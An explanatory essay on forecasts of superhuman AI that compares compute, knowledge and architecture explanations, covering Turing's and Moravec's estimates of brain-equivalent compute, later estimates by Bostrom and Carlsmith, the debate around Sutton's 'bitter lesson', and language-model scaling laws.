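# Compute, knowledge and architecture in arguments for near-term superhuman AI

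## The question and the terms it needs

Superhuman AI means artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasts of it are almost as old as the electronic computer, and many extrapolate from the steady increase in computer speed. The question is whether that trend will soon lead to superhuman AI and, if not, what is missing.

Public debate often conflates three different answers about what AI lacks. The compute answer is that processing power is the bottleneck. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that the machines of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, and that this shortage was distorting the whole field's work. The knowledge answer is that machines fail because they know too little.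 *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) claimed that a program performs a task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. The architecture answer is that nobody yet has the right design. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the AI ideas of the time might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

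The knowledge and architecture answers both deny that faster machines are enough, but they disagree about whether AI needs a new design. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no undiscovered control structure, meaning the part of a program that decides what to do next. They thought that researchers already understood deduction, analogy and generalisation well enough, and that strategies for using them were more knowledge to write down. If so, the remaining work is a very long job of collecting and encoding knowledge. If McCarthy was right, researchers could finish that job and the machine could still fail because its design was wrong from the start.

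People also hold mixtures of these views. McCarthy denied that speed was sufficient, but he conceded in the same comments that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in power. Moravec granted in *Ripples and Puddles* that the opposing view, that hardware is already sufficient and only conceptual problems remain, could seem plausible for reasoning. He called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second. The bottleneck a writer sees depends partly on the task the writer has in mind.

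### Compute and its units

Compute is the amount of calculation that a machine performs or can perform. The term covers both a total and a rate, which *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes as a stock and a flow. The two are as different as the distance a car has travelled and its speed, but writers on AI confuse them fairly often.

The usual unit for the total is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as adding 2.50 and 1.20. The rate is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A person doing one sum a second would need about six trillion years to do as many. The European Union's AI Act presumes that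 a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about what 53,000 A100s would perform in a week at their rated speed.

Earlier writers measured computing speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single machine command, such as adding one stored number to another or skipping ahead if a stored number is zero. Many instructions move or compare data without doing decimal arithmetic, so any conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s is rough. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990.

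Training compute is the total calculation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the calculation used when somebody runs the finished model on a task. Training is like learning to drive, which takes months of lessons once, and inference is like each later trip, which takes a little attention. But each person has to learn to drive separately, whereas a factory can train a program once on a very large computer and copy the result to cheap ones, as Moravec (1998) noted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

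Training and inference both account for a substantial share of total compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most of the available AI compute goes to running models. More inference compute can also improve a system's performance without further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and more training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use and from refinements after the main training run. The claim that more compute improved a system is therefore ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more in 2026 than it did in 2020. Legislators have mostly focused on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute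 and none attaches a duty to inference.

### Architecture, goal-directed action and superhuman performance

Architecture is the design of a system, including its parts and how they represent the world, learn, plan and control action. One restaurant kitchen can serve twice as many dinners as another with the same cooks, stoves and ingredients because of its layout and how orders move through it.

Machine-learning researchers also use "architecture" in a narrower sense. A modern model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and Heim and Koessler use the word for how those numbers are arranged. Most leading models use an arrangement called the transformer, which has a mechanism for giving more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Developers then build software around the model, known as scaffolding or a harness, that lets it plan ahead, use tools and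 pursue goals. The claim that the architecture has hardly changed since the transformer may therefore be true of the model but false of the whole system, which includes this software. If a harness enables a model that answers questions to complete projects, the compute camp can credit the model while the architecture camp credits the harness.

Goal-directed action means choosing and revising steps over time to bring about a result in an environment that responds. A traveller does this when the train to a job interview does not come and they check the buses, phone ahead and finally take a taxi. Telling a stranger when the train is due requires none of this. Moravec describes an animal example from a Cousteau film, in which the film-makers dropped a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside near an octopus. The octopus repeatedly probed the bowl in various ways and went back to its lair. On its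 last trip it wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, pulled, and ate the lobster. This was goal-directed action because the octopus was trying to get the lobster and changed its approach when its first attempts failed.

Finally, superhuman AI requires breadth. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division but is not superhuman AI, and neither is a program that excels only at one game or one branch of mathematics. Many classic forecasts are about human-level AI, which is a lower bar. Moravec's 1976 essay predicts machines that think as well as people, then adds a further step in which those machines work as engineers on their own hardware and software, making each generation smarter than the last. An argument for human-level AI therefore needs an extra step before it supports a forecast of superhuman AI.

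### Turing's estimates of 1950

All three answers can be traced to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He then worked out the memory, speed and programming such a machine would need.

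Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the low end and thought that most of the store probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) for the game, at least against a blind opponent. That is half of what he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of 10⁹, but Turing thought that 10⁷ was already practicable.

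Turing thought machines were already fast enough. Their components comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he counted as a margin of safety. Moravec was measuring something different when he complained 26 years later that computers were up to a million times too slow. Turing had compared one component with one nerve cell, while Moravec compared a machine that executes one instruction at a time with the combined output of all the brain's neurons working simultaneously.

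Turing called the remaining problem "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and wrote that sixty people working at his rate for fifty years might do the job if none of their work was thrown away. Working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, so he was assuming that the whole store of 10⁹ digits would be filled by hand.

He wanted a quicker method and suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. This split the problem into two parts, the child program and its education. He hoped the child program would be simple, "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", but left open whether designers should instead build in a complete system of logical inference. He also saw that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because the amount of information they carry cannot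 exceed the number given, so he wanted a language for instruction as well.

Turing's proposal outlines all the later disagreements. The machine's storage and speed are a matter of compute, education supplies its knowledge, and how much mechanism the child machine needs is a question about architecture. Turing did not claim to have settled any of these questions. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and the storage estimates he started from differed by a factor of a hundred thousand.

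### The form of the compute argument

Arguments from faster computers to human-level or superhuman AI differ in their numbers and share a form. It has four steps:

1. A requirement: how much compute the task needs.
2. A trend: how fast the available compute is growing.
3. A crossing date: when the trend reaches the requirement.
4. A software premise: by that date, or soon after, somebody will have the programs that turn the compute into intelligence.

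The requirement often comes from the brain. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*, for instance, multiplies up to 10¹¹ neurons by up to 10⁴ connections each and up to 100 firings a second, gets 10¹⁷, and trims this to 10¹⁶ because the brain does not run flat out. The crossing date is then a matter of logarithms:

years to crossing = doubling time × log₂(requirement ÷ present compute)

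*The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 1994 forecast by Eder that fits the formula. Eder predicted that computers would match brains in about forty years, because the brain had about a million times the power of computers of the time and capacity doubled about every two years. A million is very nearly twenty doublings, which take forty years at two years each.

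The formula also shows that, as long as the trend holds, even a large error in the requirement delays the date by only a couple of decades. If Eder's figure for the brain was ten times too low, the delay is less than seven years, and if it was a thousand times too low, the delay is twenty. Critics of the time did not much dispute the trend itself. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, notes on a later Moravec book, McCarthy found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

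Most disputes therefore concern the software premise. Moravec introduced it in 1976 with the words "Suppose further that software development keeps pace", reasoning that big computers are great programming aids. The LessWrong post gives him some credit for mentioning software, then asks what common scale could show that it keeps pace with hardware. Processor speed is measured in operations per second, but there is no comparable unit for how close a program is to intelligence. The premise therefore has no doubling time, and the formula cannot be used to predict when it will be met.

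Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, defends the premise by observing that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. This would support the premise if the pattern continues and covers the abilities that are still missing. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one commenter goes further and argues that suitable algorithms already exist on paper, as theoretical agents that would find good behaviour by brute search, so enough hardware must eventually suffice without any new ideas. Another replies that the number of possibilities in such a search grows so fast that the visible universe probably could not supply the computation. The reply seems right about blind search, but it does not apply to methods that learn from data.

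Those methods have changed the argument since Moravec's day. The requirement is now an amount of training compute, and Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Training also produces most of what Turing's sixty programmers would have written, so the software premise is now that known training methods will keep converting compute into the abilities AI still lacks. This is still a separate premise, but it is easier to test than the hope that programmers will keep up.

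"Near-term" here means that the crossing date falls soon after the author wrote. Turing put the machine fifty years away, and Moravec, writing in 1976, put it about ten years away. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whom the LessWrong post also quotes, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Moravec's ten years ended in the 1980s without the machine, but that does not by itself show which step of his argument failed. In 2004 Moravec said he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to wire a million small processors together, and nobody undertook it. On his account, the hardware was never built, so his 1976 premise about software was never tested.

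## The argument from brain-equivalent hardware

In this version of the argument, the requirement is brain-equivalent compute, the computer speed needed to match what a human brain does. Moravec estimated this speed in 1976 and again in 1998.

### Evolution, flight and the PDP-10

Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that if blind evolution had produced intelligence more than once, engineers should be able to produce it too, and fairly soon. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes separately from vertebrates. The ancestors of birds split from ours about 300 million years ago, and birds' most intelligent behavior relies on forebrain regions that mammals lack.

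The examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Moravec drew. Octopuses and crows show that flexible problem-solving evolved several times. But as he acknowledged, only one species has built a technological civilisation, and the forecast is about machines at that level.

He compared AI with powered flight. People knew from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible, but found it very hard to achieve with weak engines. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and that designers learn the finer points of lift and turbulence best once they have some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only machines fast enough to run them. In his view, they spent their careers looking for methods that needed less computation, often with no evidence that any existed. He expected faster computers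 to let them try rival schemes and keep what worked, and the crude early programs to help them build better ones.

A powerful engine can lift a shingle because a flat board already produces lift when tilted into the wind. The same engine would make a cart faster but would not make it fly. The analogy therefore depends on whether AI in 1976 already had methods that would work if they ran faster, which McCarthy doubted.

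To estimate how much power was enough, Moravec used the human visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as a million-point picture, renewed ten times a second. Thin layers of nerve cells apply simple operations to it, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one such layer, and he assumed that all of it works as hard as the retina does. That makes a thousand operations on each of ten pictures, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 10 seconds for one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, and so about 160 seconds for a million points:

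10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1,600,000

The PDP-10 was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this by ten, because a general-purpose computer could skip operations that were unnecessary for a given picture, and rounded the result to 100,000.

He made a second estimate by counting how much information each system could generate as it changed state. The PDP-10 could generate at most about 10 million bits a second. A nervous system of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, could generate 40 trillion. He estimated the difference as a factor of about a million. This is a high estimate for the brain because it assumes every neuron can switch independently of the others.

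Moravec then estimated when a million PDP-10s' worth of power would become affordable. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected cheap microprocessors to make it fall a thousandfold in the next ten. He reckoned that a million dollars bought about a thousand small machines in 1976, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and would buy the equivalent of a million by 1986.

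Moravec thought that a million dollars bought about a thousand PDP-10s' worth of computing power in 1976, but by his own later figures it bought that much in 1990. He recalled in 1998 that 1 MIPS, slightly more than a PDP-10 delivered, still cost $1,000 in 1990. At that price, the million-processor machine that he later regretted nobody had built would have cost about a billion dollars.

### Why seeing takes more compute than arithmetic

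AI researchers had long believed that their computers were fast enough, which Moravec attributed to the machines' success at arithmetic. In the 1950s, one computer did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. But Moravec (2000) recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that when researchers programmed the same machines to reason, the машines only matched human beginners at very narrow tasks. When connected to cameras and mechanical arms, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox: computers easily do some things that people find hard, such as long division, but struggle with things that people do without effort, such as crossing a cluttered room.

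Moravec's explanation was that computers use their hardware far more efficiently than people do when they do arithmetic. A computer adds two numbers with about as few switches as the job allows. A person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving, and processes about one digit a second. Moravec imagined a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, which would outperform an early computer by a factor of a million. The computer had looked powerful beside the clerks only because people are so bad at arithmetic.

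Vision is a fairer comparison because animals have competed to find food and escape danger for hundreds of millions of years, giving evolution time to make the visual system efficient. A computer has no easy advantage at vision, so the shortage of compute becomes obvious.

This is a good reason to take the measurement from vision, but it does not show how much compute reasoning needs. Moravec believed that most human intuition is unconscious and relies on the same compute-intensive machinery as perception, so a program that imitated only the conscious steps would stay narrow. If he was wrong, a machine could reason well with much less compute than a brain has, and his requirement would be too high for most intellectual work.

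### The estimate of 1998

By 1998 Moravec could measure the retina directly, because researchers in robot vision had written programs that did similar work. The human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results down a million fibres. Each fibre reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A good program took about 100 instructions to make one such detection:

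1,000,000 patches × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating each neuron would take more computation. In 2000 he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" that would have to be used until there was a better method.

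Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison adds little support, because nobody had measured that share and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

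The history of computer vision is better evidence. Programs running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, at 10 MIPS they could follow complicated grey patches, and at 100 MIPS they could keep a vehicle on a road. Moravec expected rough three-dimensional awareness at 1,000 MIPS and the ability to find objects in clutter at 10,000. The sequence links particular abilities to particular speeds, but its highest speed is only one ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain.

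He expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He therefore asked when brain-equivalent compute would cost about $1,000. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year by the late 1990s. He concluded that cheap machines would have brain-equivalent compute in the 2020s.

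He also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. He argued that budgets had shrunk just as fast. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traced the typical AI computer from a $10 million machine in the mid-1960s to a $10,000 workstation in the late 1980s, each with about 1 MIPS. Once these machines became more powerful in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. This was his main evidence that software keeps pace with hardware.

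### How much an error in the estimate matters

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the 1998 paper with a debate, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), between Moravec and readers including the economist Robin Hanson and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the whole brain, because the retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet with a regular structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing.

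Sandberg also made his own estimate by dividing the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, groups of around 100 neurons that each act as a unit. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links between them. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

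Another of his objections supports the opposite of what he concluded. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But scaling up from the retina by a smaller multiplier gives a lower estimate for the brain, so counting by neurons would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

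Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size. He granted that his figure could be too high if the retina was unusually efficient, or too low if the need to be thin and transparent had held it back. He rejected counts of signals altogether because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

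The reply to the signal count is strong because a method that starts from what the retina achieves already includes every mechanism inside it, known or unknown. When another commenter, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside neurons might add a factor of a hundred, Moravec could answer that the retina had those structures too. But the method only works for tissue whose achievements are known. Nobody could say what most of the cortex achieves, so Sandberg's doubt about the retina as a sample remained.

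As with Eder's forecast, the dispute affected the estimate much more than the date. A hundredfold error is about 6.6 doublings, which moves the date when computers match the brain by about 7 years at one doubling a year and about 13 at one every two years. The doubling time can matter more. Moravec put the personal computers of 1999 a millionfold short of a brain, or about 20 doublings. They would close that gap by 2019 if their power doubled every year, but not until 2039 if it doubled every two years.

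### Other forecasts and a later estimate

*One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, is a reply by the inventor and technology writer Ray Kurzweil to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to be capable of emulating a human brain by 2020, but he did not expect fast hardware to be enough, and thought the software would take until around 2030. He reasoned that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, so the brain's starting design cannot be hopelessly complicated, and most of its detail must arise as it organises itself and learns. He expected researchers to find the design by studying the brain region by region.

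Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a low estimate and worked out a high one by counting signals:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷

A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, thought the true figure could not be much above this estimate and might be far below it, since many neurons often fire together to carry one message. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high estimate between 2015 and 2024, and AI laboratories to have such machines within another ten years. He guessed that neuroscience might supply the knowledge needed for the software by about 2012.

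In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, but that, all things considered, he thought its arrival by then was less than 50 per cent likely.

Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. He relied mainly on adding up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses well enough to reproduce what the brain can do.

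The compute needed to match a human brain depends on how closely each neuron must be simulated. If a neuron only has to sum its inputs and apply a simple threshold-like rule a hundred times a second, simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Using a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour raises the figure to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If imitating each neuron requires its own artificial neural network, the total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

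Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the brain's abilities, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. Moravec's figure falls inside the plausible range, although Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs so much from the rest of the brain.

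The costs below are based on Carlsmith's 2020 price for the V100, an Nvidia chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. They also rely on the rough approximation that one instruction or operation equals one FLOP.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost in V100 chips, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | $10,000 |
| Sandberg, from signals between columns | 10¹⁶ | $1 million |
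| Bostrom, high estimate from synapses | 10¹⁷ | $10 million |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | $1,000 to $10 million |

### Whether the hardware arrived on time

Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds on schedule. Bostrom recorded in October 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which passed Moravec's figure within the predicted years. In 2020 Carlsmith listed the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion, so supercomputers also met Bostrom's high figure in time.

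Moravec's forecast was about cheap machines, and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s still cost ten times his target price in 2020. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. In an earlier analysis of graphics processors, which include the V100, it found slower doubling, every 2.46 years for all of them and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. At these rates, the cost of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would fall by a factor of between five and twelve over six years, to between $900 and $1,900 in 2026.

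On that calculation, the hardware Moravec predicted arrived about when he expected. Kurzweil's date was too early by the same standard, because $1,000 bought only about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware costs roughly $9,000 to $19,000 in 2026, which is too much for a home computer but trivial for a company.

These prices make the hardware look like somewhat better value than it is. They cover only the chip, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such figures leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Chips also run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises a popular measure of progress that mixes 16-bit numbers with much coarser 4-bit ones, which makes the improvement look nearly twice as large.

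Programs also run slower than a chip's rated speed. Carlsmith warned that a machine matching the brain would need enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. Moravec ran into this problem in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop computer.

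Moravec had also expected general-purpose computers to reach brain-equivalent power. In the 1998 debate Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, argued that specialised circuits might reach it sooner. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware showed the value of such circuits but suspected that the advantage would not last. The chips that eventually reached his figure, at close to the price he had predicted, were developed from that graphics hardware.

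The arrival of the hardware does not directly test the software premise, because Moravec gave no fixed delay between the two. One of his smaller forecasts is easier to check. In 2000 he wrote that by about 2010 there might be human-sized robots with the minds of lizards, running at 5,000 MIPS, that people could program for almost any simple chore. High-end personal computers were then reaching 1,000 MIPS, so the necessary speed was two or three doublings away. No such robot was on sale in 2010. Moravec could answer that the large robot industry he was counting on had not appeared either, but then progress would depend on investment and engineering as well as speed.

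Carlsmith said explicitly that his estimates did not imply that human-level AI would arrive soon, because creating the right software might be very hard. In machine learning, hardware that can run a model may also be far too small to train it. He cited an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. For this reason, his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using estimates of the brain's compute to work out how much compute training would take.

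### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted for the sake of argument that the hardware would come, but disputed the evidence that progress in AI follows it. He said that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI. But its examples were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They chose problems that seemed limited by knowledge, and blamed slow progress on the huge amount of it still to be encoded. If they were right, faster machines would not help much with their problems, and Moravec's examples were not evidence to the contrary.

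Moravec drew his evidence from too narrow a range of problems to show whether more computing power improves AI in general. It may well help with the kinds of problems he chose and do nothing for others.

Hanson also asked whose computers were supposed to determine the speed of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that the political fallout would destroy the funding, and later sketched staffing scenarios to show that a handful of people could not do enough trial and error. That was a sensible answer, but it makes the number of researchers a limit on progress alongside computing power.

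Moravec said that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether, in that case, faster hardware might not help AI acquire those terabytes. Moravec did not answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but held that under the conditions of 1998 computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

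He gave two reasons to expect the rest to follow. First, evolution had produced human intelligence with at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting all the failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that work. Second, a commercial robot industry would pay for the missing experiments and data, because robots that cannot cope with the physical world do not sell. He also pointed to progress in robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across country by the time he wrote.

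Hanson made the stronger case. The robots were another example from a field limited by processor speed, and the evolutionary argument shows that a search can succeed, but not how long engineers would take to repeat it. Once Moravec had agreed that intelligence needs terabytes of knowledge, he needed to explain where that knowledge would come from, and his answer, commercial robots, was a guess about the future.

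His own 1998 paper contained a better answer, which he did not use. Hanson treats each field as limited by either speed or knowledge, but faster machines can turn a knowledge-limited field into a speed-limited one by letting programs learn what people once had to write down. Character-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned to recognise words from hundreds of hours of speech. People still had to supply the speech, which the university collected from thousands of volunteers by offering them pizza and ice cream.

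## The argument from training compute

Moravec asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. If programs learn most of what they do, forecasters also need to know how much computation training them takes. A newborn baby has most of the neurons it will ever have but needs years of experience before it can read a map or keep accounts. Machines can likewise need far more computation to train than to run, as Carlsmith's image classifier did.

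Training also produces the software, so forecasters need to know how much training would be enough to produce an intelligent program. They no longer have to guess when programmers will work out how to write one.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how forecasting methods changed as a result. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each used the brain's speed to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive in the late 2020s. In 2020, Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain.

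### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, who helped found the study of programs that learn from rewards, made the best-known case for relying on learning. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

He attributed this to the length of research projects. A researcher's computing power stays about the same over a year or two, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it is available soon after the project ends. By then the built-in knowledge has made the program complicated and harder to scale up, and a simpler program that can use the extra computation overtakes it.

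Sutton gave four examples:

- In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- In Go, researchers spent another 20 years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs succeeded when they combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won.
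- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

He concluded that researchers should build in methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered. He thought two kinds of method could use almost unlimited computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

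Hanson criticized Moravec for relying on too narrow a set of fields: chess, speech and vision. The same criticism applies to Sutton's argument, which uses those fields too. Sutton's best answer is that the success of statistics in speech recognition gradually changed all of language processing, the kind of field that researchers had considered limited by knowledge.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" does not support any particular date for superhuman AI. Sutton wrote that the human-knowledge approach lost when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He did not estimate how long finding such a means takes. His lesson is about which methods win in the long run, so a forecast also needs an estimate of the compute required and a trend in the compute available.

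### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that every success Sutton could point to had needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that learning had only moved that ingenuity elsewhere.

Brooks's main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard program for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture. Otherwise, he wrote, the network would have to learn this from examples, using many times the computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colours a camera records change with the light, and the network had not learned to allow for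 that. Engineers could fix this by collecting and labelling far more pictures, but Brooks counted that as another way for people to put knowledge into the network.

Sutton had already mentioned convolution, so he and Brooks disagreed only about how much it mattered. Convolution builds in knowledge that applies to photographs of anything, whereas a rule about the colour of stop signs applies to one kind of object. Sutton's claim still holds if the knowledge that people build in becomes more general over time, and his examples fit that pattern. But Brooks was right that somebody still has to invent the general design, and a graph of computing power does not show when that will happen.

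Brooks also thought that the approach would become too expensive. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts against the brain's 20, and some chip designers reported that the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. Costs rose, but the companies paid them. The performance of AI chips per dollar also kept doubling about every two years, partly because engineers designed chips specifically for AI. Brooks had foreseen those chips and counted them as another example of human ingenuity.

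### Scaling laws

Sutton's lesson does not specify how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. A scaling law does, for one kind of improvement. For language models a common form is:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error on text it has not seen, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Researchers find A, B, α and β by training models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

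If α and β are both 0.3, which is close to published values for language models, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term, and using ten times as much text halves the third. Doing both halves the avoidable error and takes about a hundred times the compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Halving the avoidable error again takes another hundredfold. Because the improvement is regular, a company can estimate a large model's error from those of smaller models before training it.

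The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its error is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. The average error over a huge amount of text does not show whether the model can multiply or find a bug in a program. A model could learn to multiply with hardly any change in its average error, because few sentences contain multiplications.

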